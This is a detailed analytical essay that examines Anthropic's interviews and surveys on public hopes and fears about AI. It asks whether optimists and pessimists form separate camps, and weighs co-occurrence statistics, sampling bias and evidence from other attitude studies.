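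Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to think AI threatened their job. Among people who said who gained from their productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. However, Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of respondents, using clues in what they said. It treated mentioning homework as a sign of being early-career, and running a business or hiring staff as a sign of being senior. The comparison is therefore partly between students and business owners, who can't be laid off.

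Young people have some reason to worry. In its labour market study, Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in them had fallen by 14% since 2022. That drop was barely statistically significant. Newer American employment records, through June 2026, show a larger effect. Employment in this age group in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, while experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

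Anthropic also compared people's fear of losing their jobs with how much AI had changed the speed of their work, rated from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), with 4 meaning no change. The relationship was U-shaped. People whom AI slowed down were more likely to feel threatened, including artists and writers who found it too rigid for their own work but still expected it to take their jobs. Among everyone else, the fear was more common the more AI sped up their work. Anthropic's explanation is that people become less sure a job will last when the time it takes is shrinking quickly.

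The April link between speed and job worries is compatible with the weak correlation between economic hope and fear in the March report. That correlation, 0.16, is still positive, so in both analyses people who benefited more tended to worry more. Anthropic doesn't give a correlation for speed and fear, so the April link may not be any stronger than the March one.

The two analyses also measured different benefits and fears. Economic empowerment includes gains such as earning more or starting a business, which someone can have without working faster at their job. Speed is closer to saving time, which Anthropic paired with illusory productivity. An accountant in the April analysis built a tool that cut a two-hour task to 15 minutes. If this accountant also feared losing their job, the gain would fall under saving time and the fear under displacement, so the interview would not count as a co-occurrence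 in either tension.

The April finding therefore suggests that the weak economic correlation is partly due to how Anthropic chose the pairs. AI's ability to do an employee's work quickly both helps the employee and gives them a reason to fear displacement. Pairing displacement with speed instead of empowerment might have produced a stronger correlation, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to check.

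People's occupations could also explain the speed finding. Software developers reported some of the largest productivity gains and work in jobs highly exposed to AI, so they could produce the pattern even if speed didn't affect how worried any individual developer was. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026, and in most waves asked people to estimate the chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. In the final wave, they also asked people who didn't use AI at work.

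AI users put the chance at 25% on average, and other workers at 18%. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who used AI ten more hours a week gave estimates averaging 3.2 percentage points higher. The most fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming and technology design, while the less fearful used it more for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn how replaceable they are by watching AI do the central parts of their job. They measured hours of use, not speed, but their results make it less likely that occupation fully explains Anthropic's finding. They found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job postings in exposed occupations.

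Anthropic's survey of the American public found the opposite pattern. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it. The results may differ partly because worry is not the same as estimated risk. A programmer might see a one in four chance of losing their job but not worry, because they expect to find another. People who dislike or fear AI may also avoid using it, which would make non-users more worried even if using AI doesn't reassure anyone.

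### People who hand over whole tasks

Anthropic published the first results of its Economic Index Survey in June 2026. Unlike the interviews, the survey asked people directly about their work, and Anthropic linked their answers to records of how they used Claude between mid-May and early June. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, leaving about 9,700 people. Around 30% worked in computing or mathematics, and only 12% were women.

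For each person, Anthropic calculated the share of sessions in which Claude did a task with little or no input. People with a high share were more optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year in all six areas the survey covered: pay, job security, finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The differences were largest for pay and finding a new job. These people also gave higher estimates of how much of their work AI could already do.

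The measure shows how much people delegate, not how much they use Claude. Someone who opens it twice a week and hands over whole tasks would score higher than someone who works through problems with it all day. Enthusiasts may also be more willing to delegate in the first place. Anthropic tried to account for this by adjusting for how long people had used Claude.ai, which hardly changed the results, but early users aren't necessarily the most enthusiastic.

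These results are compatible with the April finding that people with larger speedups felt more threatened. Anthropic reported how delegation related to the share of people who expected a positive effect, but not the share who expected a negative one. People who delegate more could include both more optimists and more pessimists if fewer of them are neutral. Delegating a task also doesn't always make the work much faster.

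Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as a reason. So about 4% of the whole sample expected AI to contribute to losing their job that soon. Respondents were more worried about junior colleagues, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. A manager who expects AI to bring higher pay for themselves and redundancies among junior staff has both a hope and a fear, but the junior staff bear most of the risk.

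Most people said that AI had made their skills more valuable (57%), and most said that they were learning more with it (68%). People who delegated more to AI were more likely to say that their skills had become more valuable, but about as likely as others to say that they were learning more.

Anthropic didn't report how many people worried about losing skills, and it acknowledged that these self-assessments can't rule out that people were losing them. For example, a programmer might be in greater demand for directing AI agents while getting worse at writing code without them. That programmer would answer both of the survey's questions about skills positively, and the loss would become apparent only when they had to work without AI.

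## Whether the answers rule out camps

The interviews rule out the simplest kind of camps, in which optimists talk mostly about AI's benefits and pessimists mostly about its harms, but there could still be two groups that each see both sides and lean firmly in opposite directions. Checking for those groups would require the number of people at each level of overall sentiment, which Anthropic's main report doesn't give.

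### How positive people were

Claude rated each transcript's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted a score of 5 or more as positive. The share of respondents who were positive was 67% overall and at least 60% in every country. So respondents did differ in their overall attitude to AI, though most were positive.

A chart in the same report puts the average rate of "negative sentiment" at 33%. This and the 67% rated positive add up to 100%, leaving no separate share for the neutral score of 4 on the seven-point scale. The 33% therefore almost certainly includes neutral transcripts, and the share with negative scores (1 to 3) could be much smaller.

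A score of 4 is also ambiguous. Someone who is both thrilled and terrified by AI might get a 4, and so might someone who finds it mildly useful and rarely thinks about it. Only the first person fits Anthropic's headline, because the second feels little hope or alarm.

Anthropic found that worry about jobs and the economy predicted sentiment towards AI more strongly than any other concern. This worry may lead some people to view AI negatively overall, despite their hopes for it.

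But even the strongest predictor can be fairly weak, and the main report doesn't give the strength of the link between worry about jobs and sentiment towards AI. Suppose half of those who worried about jobs were positive about AI. To reach 67% overall, about 72% of everyone else would have to be positive. That is a clear difference, even though half of the worried group is positive. Some of the link may also come from the method, because Claude rated both worry and sentiment from the same transcript, and a long passage about layoffs makes an interview sound more negative.

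### Differences between regions

Anthropic published both figures for twelve regions. The middle column below is the one it called negative.

| Region | Respondents (approximate) | Not rated positive | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
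| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Central Asia | Under 1,000 | 31.1% | 15.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Regions that worried more about jobs were generally less positive about AI, with a correlation of about 0.73 across the twelve regions. Central Asia was an exception, with the least worry about jobs but only middling sentiment. Correlations between regional averages can be much stronger than those between individuals, so this figure doesn't show how closely job worry and sentiment were related among individuals.

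In Sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and South Asia, 17% or 18% of interviewees had no concerns at all, about twice the share in North America, Oceania and Western Europe (8% or 9%). Anthropic offers several explanations for the more positive mood in poorer countries. People there tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead. AI may not have entered their work yet, so losing a job to it feels abstract. They may also have more urgent economic problems. Finally, Claude users in these countries may be unusually keen early adopters.

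These differences don't divide the regions into camps. In every region, at least 64% of people were positive and at least 82% voiced a concern. By calculation, region accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in whether a person was positive, so an optimist and a pessimist are far more likely to live in the same region than a map of the averages might suggest.

Regions also differed in what people worried about. Governance was raised by 18% of people in North America and 19% in Oceania, compared with 12% in East Asia. Surveillance came up in 17% of Western European interviews and 7% of East Asian ones. East Asians worried more than average about cognitive atrophy (18%) and the loss of meaning (13%), and were the most likely to want personal transformation from AI (19%).

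The East Asian figures fit Anthropic's view that people organise themselves around what they value, since both the hope and the fears are about what AI does to a person. But the gaps for the two fears are under two percentage points. To show that values divide people better than optimism and pessimism do, Anthropic would have to compare the two ways of dividing them, which the main report doesn't do.

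### What camps would look like in the data

The most direct evidence would be the number of people at each sentiment score. Here are two invented populations:

| Sentiment score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1% | 3% | 9% | 20% | 34% | 25% | 8% |
| Two camps | 8% | 14% | 8% | 3% | 8% | 34% | 25% |

In both distributions, 67% of people score 5 or more and the average score is 4.9, so the 67% figure fits either one equally well. The first has a single peak at 5, with most people close to it, while the second has peaks at 2 and 6 and only 3% of people at the neutral score between them.

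Even a single peak in the real scores wouldn't rule out camps, because the interview itself may push scores towards the middle. Everyone has to describe a magic-wand wish and name a danger, whether they oppose AI or are enthusiastic about it, so Claude rates transcripts that contain some of each. It would be better to ask people directly how they feel about AI on balance, and how strongly.

Researchers could also list everything each person raised, along with that person's sentiment, and test whether two or more distinct types of people fit the data better than a smooth range. The main report doesn't include such a test.

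The co-occurrence figures do give some evidence, however. Suppose two thirds of users are optimists and one third are pessimists, and each group talks mostly about its own side. Among the optimists, 45% praise AI for learning and 10% worry about cognitive atrophy. Among the pessimists, 10% praise it for learning and 30% worry about atrophy. Overall, 33% would raise the benefit and 17% the harm, as in the real interviews. But only 4% would raise both, compared with 5.6% by chance, which is a lift of about 0.7.

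The observed lift was at least 1.6 in all five tensions. People who raised a benefit were more likely than others to raise its harm, whereas in a population divided into camps they would be less likely to. This is the March report's best evidence against camps, so it matters whether something other than people's views could have produced it.

### Volunteers who already use Claude

Everyone in the study had a Claude account and chose to answer. Abhishek Nagaraj, a professor at Berkeley's Haas School of Business, wrote that the results need "a big asterisk" for this reason. His post was read out in The AI Daily Brief's podcast episode about the study, *What People Really Want From AI* (2026). He is optimistic about AI interviewers but asked whether the study measured how people in general see AI or only what these 81,000 users think. Claude's users probably differ from those of other chatbots,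 and those differences may vary between countries and occupations.

Nagaraj also complained that the report had hardly any disclaimers about the sample apart from a paragraph below the appendix. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic says in the main text that these were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it. But it says this well after claiming that hope and alarm "didn't divide people into camps", and it doesn't limit that claim to Claude users.

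An anonymous Twitter user called Librarian Shipwreck went further, saying that it is unsurprising that AI users mostly favour AI and that the study reveals little about wider attitudes. The host of The AI Daily Brief accepted that nobody should assume everyone else is as positive as users are. But he objected to what he saw as a habit of treating users' opinions as less legitimate than those of people who avoid AI. He argued that billions of people use AI and that the study shows they have serious concerns too.

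He is right that users' views matter, and the interviews are good evidence that many users have mixed feelings. But neither point answers the objection about camps. If most people who reject AI also refuse to use it, even a careful study of users will find mainly one camp and the people between the two.

Some reluctant users were probably also missing. Anthropic noted in April that the study covered only personal accounts, so employees required to use Claude through a company account would not have seen the invitation there. They may resent AI more than people who signed up themselves.

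The choice of sample can also create a link between a benefit and its harm. In an imagined group of 1,000 people, 200 value a benefit and 200 fear the matching harm. The two are unrelated, so 40 people do both by chance. If half of the 160 people who have only the fear refuse to use AI and everyone else uses it, there are 920 users. Of the 120 users who have the fear, 40 also value the benefit, which raises lift from 1 to about 1.5.

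This selection effect depends on fear keeping people away from AI. If people who see no benefit in AI avoid it at the same rate whether or not they fear it, lift stays at 1. Fear probably keeps some people away, so selection could explain part of the weaker links. Selection would have to be much stronger to produce the lift of 3.0 for emotional support and dependence.

### A question that asks for the opposite

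The question about concerns invited people to name the harm that matches their hope. Anthropic replies that this can't fully explain why the two occur together. If it did, co-occurrence should be roughly uniform across tensions and groups, but lift ranged from 1.6 to 3.0.

Part of that range is due to the lower ceiling on lift for common subjects, though phi was still about twice as high for the emotional tension as for the economic one. A bigger problem is that the question could affect some tensions more than others, because some hopes have a more obvious opposite. Someone who wants an AI companion, when asked what could go wrong, will easily think of becoming too attached. Someone who wants to start a business might name scams, unreliable output, taxes on AI or a rival with a better model before thinking of people losing jobs. The question alone could therefore produce strong co-occurrence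 for emotional support and weak co-occurrence for economic empowerment, which is what Anthropic found.

A rough estimate suggests that the wording of the question doesn't explain the whole link behind the emotional tension. The question referred to the person's main hope, and about 3.6% of all respondents mainly wanted mental health support or a romantic connection with an AI. Even if every one of them raised dependence only because of the question, removing them would still leave a lift of about 2 among everyone else. The estimate is rough because Anthropic doesn't break down all the wishes under personal transformation, and others may have involved emotional support.

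Anthropic's second reply is that some tensions were lopsided in certain groups. Teachers, for instance, had seen cognitive atrophy far more often than tradespeople had, although the interviewer followed the same script with both. This is good evidence that people drew on their own lives instead of repeating an idea from the interviewer. It is weaker evidence about co-occurrence, because the figures count one side of a tension at a time, and the question could still have led people in both groups to connect that side with their hopes. Lift or phi within each group would be more informative.

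The third reply is that people who were excited about emotional support worried more about depending on it than about losing it. The wording of the question can't easily explain this, since losing access would be the more literal answer to it. But Anthropic doesn't give the numbers, and makes this comparison for only one of the five tensions.

The order of the questions could also have hidden some fears. The question about concerns came after several about hopes, and Anthropic notes that people may have put in less effort later in the interview. A tired respondent who briefly mentioned one danger might have raised the matching harm if asked earlier.

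### Talkative people

A person who writes three pages will mention more subjects than one who writes three lines, including more benefits and more harms. Benefits and harms will therefore tend to appear in the same interviews even if nobody connects them.

The size of this effect depends on how uneven people are. Suppose half of respondents are talkative, half are brief, and nothing else links the subjects they raise. Then lift comes out as follows:

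| How much more often talkative people raise each subject | Lift |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 1.0 |
| 3 times as often | 1.25 |
| 8 times as often | 1.6 |
| Brief people never raise any | 2.0 |

Differences in talkativeness could explain a modest part of the links, but on this simple model the difference would have to be eightfold to fully explain even the weakest. They couldn't produce the 3.0 for the emotional tension unless a much smaller group did most of the talking. In the learning example, where the two groups talk mostly about their own side, they could at most double the lift from 0.7 to 1.4, which is still below any that Anthropic found.

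Anthropic's reply about uniformity is stronger against talkativeness than against the question effect, because general talkativeness should raise lift by about the same factor in every tension. Even if talkativeness explained all of the lowest lift, 1.6, the emotional tension would still occur almost twice as often as talkativeness predicts.

A more specific version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Some people are much more willing than others to tell a machine about their private lives. In the study's appendix, which *Compacting* quotes, Anthropic reports that people were unexpectedly candid about grief, mental health crises and failed relationships, perhaps because there is "little social cost to vulnerability" when no human is listening. People who confide in Claude at home are probably also the ones who confide in an interviewer based on Claude. They would be more likely to mention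 both comfort and dependence, while a reserved person with the same experiences would mention neither. This would strengthen the apparent link between emotional comfort and dependence without affecting the other links much.

### One model family throughout

Claude asked the questions, chose the follow-ups, and then classified the hopes and fears each person expressed. If it tends to treat AI as both good and bad, that tendency could bias the results at each stage.

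Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) study digital technology through interviews. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, they note that Anthropic didn't disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the interviewer's follow-up questions. They also argue that an AI has no life history or point of view to reflect on, but still isn't neutral, because it can pick up assumptions from its training data and developers.

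Their broader argument, that interviewing requires human empathy, doesn't bear much on whether users form camps, because an interviewer without empathy could still count optimists and pessimists accurately. The missing prompts matter more, because if Anthropic told Claude to explore conflicts between hopes and fears, some of the tensions would be a result of that instruction. In one published interview, Claude did suggest that a participant had described a tension, but it could have done so without being told to.

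Using Claude as the only interviewer makes the interviews more consistent, which helps when comparing countries, but a consistent interviewer can also have a consistent bias. One reaction quoted on The AI Daily Brief was that using Claude "removes the interviewer bias problem" because it can keep the same structure in 70 languages. According to *Compacting*, almost 400 people worked on the World Bank's 60,000 interviews. If one of those researchers tended to ask leading questions, that affected a small part of the study, and colleagues with other habits may have balanced it out. If Claude had such a habit, it would affect all 80,508 interviews, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce the bias.

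Evidence from other studies on how well AI codes interviews is mixed. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared AI ratings of 100 interview excerpts with 2,400 human judgements, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.74 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.68, about the same as the agreement between the human raters. But the models rated characteristics of responses, which is a different, and probably easier, task than deciding whether someone fears emotional dependence.

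Coding errors matter more when they differ between groups. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues (2025) in which AI coders' mistakes were related to interviewees' gender, education and refugee status, and biased the conclusions. Something similar could affect Anthropic's regional comparisons. If Claude reads polite Portuguese as more enthusiastic than equally polite German, some of the roughly nine-point gap between Latin America and Western Europe comes from that misreading.

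A partial remedy is to have people code some of the transcripts too. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), another study with an AI interviewer, two trained researchers checked the machine's coding against a structured codebook. Anthropic's hand checks of the tensions would be more useful if the coders read only what respondents wrote, so that the interviewer's remarks about conflict couldn't influence them. A model from another company could code all the interviews the same way.

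### Comparing matched and mismatched pairs

With five benefits and five harms there are 25 possible pairs. Anthropic's tensions are five of these, and the other 20 are mismatched, such as emotional support and cognitive atrophy. If the matched pairs co-occur only because some people talk more, the mismatched ones should co-occur about as strongly. The check would work like this:

1. Sort the interviews by how much the respondent wrote, leaving out the interviewer's words, and divide them into ten groups of similar length.
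2. Within each group, calculate phi and lift for all 25 pairs.
3. For each benefit, compare its link to the matching harm with its links to the other four, taking into account how common each harm is.

Suppose that among interviews of similar length, people who valued emotional support were three times as likely as average to fear dependence, but no more likely to fear cognitive atrophy or losing a job. Talkativeness would then be unlikely to explain the link between valuing emotional support and fearing dependence. If they were three times as likely to raise every harm, the link would only show that they worry more, or think more about AI in general.

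Anthropic's main report gives figures only for matched pairs. *Compacting* and *What do you want from AI?*, the two essays that draw on the appendix, don't mention any comparison with mismatched pairs. The appendix does separate firsthand from anticipated accounts, but that doesn't replace the comparison, since talkative people can have more to say about both.

The comparison wouldn't remove the effect of asking people for harms that match their hopes. To do that, Anthropic would need to ask a random half of people what worries them about AI before mentioning any vision, and see whether they still named the matching harm. It could also learn something from the interviews it already has by counting only the fears people raised before the interviewer asked for one. The app developer and the game maker both raised fears while still describing what they wanted.

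## What other studies find about mixed attitudes

Other studies also find that most people see both good and bad in AI. But when researchers measure how strongly people hold each view, those who like AI more tend to fear it less. In Anthropic's interviews, people who raised a benefit were more likely than others to raise the related harm. Both can be true, because people can mention a benefit or harm without feeling strongly about it.

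### Measuring liking and fear separately

*Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2020) reports a May 2019 survey that asked 100 British workers how far they agreed with 32 statements about AI. Half the statements were positive, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and half were negative, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". Schepman and Rodway dropped one person who failed all the attention checks.

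They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for statements that people tend to answer similarly. Twelve of the positive statements formed one scale and eight of the negative ones formed another, whereas one scale would have been enough if fearing AI were simply the opposite of liking it. A single general attitude accounted for only 48% of the variation the statements shared, well below the usual 85% threshold, so they advised against combining the scales into one score.

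People who scored high on the positive scale still tended to score low on the negative one, with a correlation of about −0.59. If liking and fear were exact opposites, the correlation would be −1. (The paper gives 0.59 because the researchers reversed the scores on the negative scale.)

In Anthropic's five tensions, the correlations were positive, averaging 0.25. This is probably because the interviews recorded whether someone discussed a subject, while the scale measures how far they agree with a judgement. Students may all talk about both learning and cognitive atrophy, but those who think the gain is worth the risk would score high on liking and low on fear on the scale, and the others would score the reverse. So these correlations don't show that the same people feel both strong hope and strong alarm.

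In the 2019 answers, most workers held both positive and negative beliefs about AI, but far fewer may have had strong feelings both ways. Of the 99 workers, 86 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 75 agreed that it threatens people's job security, so at least 62 must have agreed with both. These are mild beliefs that a person could hold without much feeling either way. Only 69 found AI exciting, and 41 said they shiver with discomfort when they think about its future uses, so as few as 11 may have felt both.

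The sample was small, and the survey took place more than three years before ChatGPT was released. But positive and negative attitudes again formed two separate scales when Schepman and Rodway tested a ten-statement version on a representative sample of 500 people in the UK in 2024 (*Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, 2026).

### Groups in a mixed population

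Measuring liking and fear of AI on separate scales gives four groups: people high on liking and low on fear, the reverse, high on both, and low on both. If people were split into opposing camps, they would fall into the first two groups. Anthropic's headline describes people who are high on both, while those who are low on both don't much care about AI. A population can include all four groups and many people in the middle, so finding some enthusiasts and some skeptics doesn't mean that everyone belongs to one side.

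Shum and Lau's *Perils, power and promises* (2024) gave Schepman and Rodway's scale to 740 smartphone users in Hong Kong, aged 45 to 78, in June 2023. In this sample the statements formed three scales, covering AI's dangers, its abilities and its benefits. The researchers then used latent profile analysis, which assumes that a population is a mixture of several groups, each with its own average on every scale, and looks for the averages and group sizes that best fit the answers. They found three groups:

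- Enthusiasts (18.4%) scored high on benefits and abilities and low on dangers.
- Skeptics (12.3%) scored high on dangers and low on the other two.
- The Indecisive (69.3%) had moderate scores on all three.

This is poor evidence that people fall into two camps with few in the middle. This kind of analysis can divide people into groups even when they form a single cluster, so the enthusiasts and skeptics may just be the two ends of a continuous range.

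Shum and Lau conclude that most of their respondents were ambivalent, appreciating AI's potential while aware of its dangers. That may be right, but people also give moderate answers when they have no firm opinion. *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance*, a study of psychology students and trainee psychotherapists, distinguished ambivalence from moderate answers. About 37% gave moderate answers to nearly everything, while 8.8% were in a group that recognised AI's potential but also worried about its risks and about relying on it too much.

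*Beyond Positive or Negative* (Song, Hu and Li, 2026) found that a similarly small group, about 6% of 379 first-year university students in China, thought AI highly capable but were also anxious about using it and saw it as a threat to their careers. These students, only about 23 people, were also among the most active in preparing for a career. Another 37.5% belonged to a group the researchers called Anxious Acceptance, so the 6% probably doesn't include everyone with mixed feelings. A further 37% were detached. They felt relatively little threat but also did the least to prepare, so they may have worried less because they weren't interested.

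Song and colleagues also explain why hope and fear might go together. If AI can do a task well, it can help the person who does that task or replace them, so someone who becomes more impressed by AI may also become more worried. This is close to Anthropic's idea that a benefit and its harm come from the same capability. The explanation fits the 6% well, but it fits the Hong Kong enthusiasts less well, because they rated AI's abilities highly and its dangers low.

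### One question in 24 countries

Anthropic wrote that people organise themselves around what they value, not into optimists and pessimists. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) studied how values relate to opinions of AI, using early data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Interviewing began in 2024 in 16 countries and in 2025 in the other eight.

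The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among the 33,803 people who chose one or the other, 57% said good. Of the whole sample, 12% had never heard of AI and 5% said they didn't know.

Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI, and then checked how each group had answered the AI question. If optimism and pessimism about AI followed from people's broader values, some groups would have been overwhelmingly favourable and others overwhelmingly hostile.

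The most favourable group, secular people with liberal views on private life and relatively little trust in institutions, was 62% favourable towards AI. The least favourable, religious people with traditional views on family morality, was 49% favourable. But another religious group, with more trust in institutions, reached 61%, and the most secular and cosmopolitan group only 54%. Group membership explained just 0.7% of the variation in whether people thought AI was good or bad, about as little as region explained among Claude users.

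The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. A statistical model using that answer and hundreds of others could distinguish a person who thought AI was good from one who thought it was bad about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Flanders and Nungsari write that "no profile is an AI camp". This claim is about their value groups, and there could still be camps that cut across them, with passionate supporters and opponents equally common in every group. The result also gives little support to Anthropic's alternative, because people's values were a poor guide to their overall opinions of AI, though values might still explain which benefits and harms people care about.

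The survey can't show mixed feelings either. Someone who expects AI to both cure diseases and destroy jobs still has to answer "good", "bad" or "don't know", and that answer would look the same as one from someone who has only thought about one side.

The analysis was exploratory, and many people ended up in different groups when the researchers built the groups in other ways. But values still explained only about 1% of the variation in two versions that gave every country equal weight.

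### The American public

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, whom the Claude interviews could not reach. The polling company YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025, with people aged 16 and over. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people no longer being able to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. When choosing their top three hopes, 48% included curing disease and 36% included helping people with disabilities.

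Anthropic summed this up by saying that Americans want AI's benefits but fear the disruption. That is true of Americans as a whole, but totals from two lists don't show how many people do both. 48% ranked cures among their top hopes and 64% worried about job loss. Since these add up to 112%, at least 12% must have done both. The overlap could be as high as 48%, if everyone who hoped for cures also worried about jobs. If the two were unrelated, it would be about 31%.

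Even the exact overlap would need careful interpretation, because people could choose only three hopes but any number of fears. Someone who ranked cures fourth would not count as hoping for them, while anyone at least "somewhat worried" about jobs would count as worried. Anthropic could learn more by comparing each person's fears with a rating of how much benefit they expect from AI.

Its published figures do allow one rough comparison of reliance and fear. The survey asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. That gives a lift of roughly 0.8, so people who relied on AI were less likely than average to fear dependency. In the Claude interviews, learning and cognitive atrophy had a lift of at least 1.6.

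The two comparisons suggest that the pattern among Claude users may not hold for the whole public, though they aren't equivalent, because relying on AI isn't the same as learning from it. A national survey includes many people who never use AI, while the Claude interviews presumably include none. People who never use AI can worry that it will stop children from thinking, but would lose nothing if it disappeared. Of Americans who never use AI at work, 62% worried about dependency, compared with 46% of those who use it there daily. The 6% who use AI every day both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, though Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

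Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used another national survey, from the Pew Research Center, to group 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. Four groups fit the data best, which they named Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%).

If nearly three in ten Americans are extremely alarmed, a study of Claude users may miss most of a large pessimistic group. The four groups don't include an equally large group of enthusiasts, but questions about risk are better at measuring degrees of worry than at identifying enthusiasts.

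The groups that were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that people's worldviews shape their fears across subjects. It could also mean that some people simply worry more than others.

Rafe and colleagues also note that in large surveys, a majority of American adults say they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. They may still be excited. Letting people answer that they are equally excited and concerned would catch some of the mixed feelings, but like a neutral sentiment score, that answer could mean they feel both strongly or feel little of either. Two separate ratings, as on Schepman and Rodway's scale, would distinguish these cases.

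### The 1,250 earlier interviews

Anthropic first tested the interviewer by asking 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists about AI at work, then published the transcripts. Anthropic emphasised optimism, reporting that people were positive about AI's role in their work and discussed most topics positively.

In the same report, 86% of respondents from the general workforce said AI saves them time and 55% expressed anxiety about what it would do to their future, so at least 41% must have reported both. Visual artists and game developers were highly satisfied but also highly worried. Scientists were also mostly satisfied but worried much less, partly because they didn't think AI could do the core of their research.

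Hacker News user jp8585 announced a different reading of the same transcripts in *We ran Anthropic's interviews through structured LLM analysis*. After more than 20 experiments in processing them, the team behind it had language models review every interview in depth. The team reported that 85.7% of people, about 1,070, had "unresolved tensions". In the discussion, jp8585 argued that people are torn by AI rather than simply happy about it.

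Anthropic's statement about positive sentiment is about topics, while the 85.7% is a share of people, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who speaks warmly about nine topics and is torn about a tenth counts toward both.

The figure is also high because even minor conflicts count. The examples jp8585 gives are efficiency against quality and convenience against skill. Almost anyone who uses AI at work has noticed that fast output may need correcting. One mathematician told Anthropic that, with the time spent checking its output, using AI took about as long as working without it. That is a conflict between efficiency and quality, but someone can make this complaint about a tool without being alarmed.

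A person is also counted if they have just one tension, so the total rises quickly with the number of possible tensions. If there were five, each affecting 32% of people independently, about 85% would have at least one.

Anthropic's later count of the five tensions among Claude users was much stricter. Adding up the shares of people who raised both sides of each tension gives about 51%, so at most around half of respondents raised both sides of any tension, and fewer did if some people raised both sides of several. Those interviews involved different people and weren't only about work, but the different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 51% and 85.7%.

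How many people have unresolved tensions also depends on what "unresolved" means. A data quality manager in the first trial compared AI to help with a foreign language, which can come from a tutor who teaches you or a translation app that doesn't. They had noticed the conflict between convenience and skill and chosen to use AI as a tutor, which may or may not count as resolving it. Anthropic found that only 8% of professionals expressed anxiety without any clear plan for dealing with it. Since people can have a plan and still feel torn, 8% is probably too low as an estimate of unresolved tensions, but it shows how much the definition matters.

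Several readers on Hacker News distrusted the analysis because the write-up read like the work of a language model. jp8585 replied that the aim "was not to be scientific" but to bring out deeper meanings in the interviews. A better test is whether people who read the transcripts find the same tensions as the model. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which used the same 1,250 transcripts to study how AI hides the way people work, ran a similar check. Two human coders agreed exactly with its model on 83% and 86% of 250 judgements about how prominent a theme was in an interview. jp8585 offered to share the coded data, so other researchers could check the 85.7% figure in the same way.
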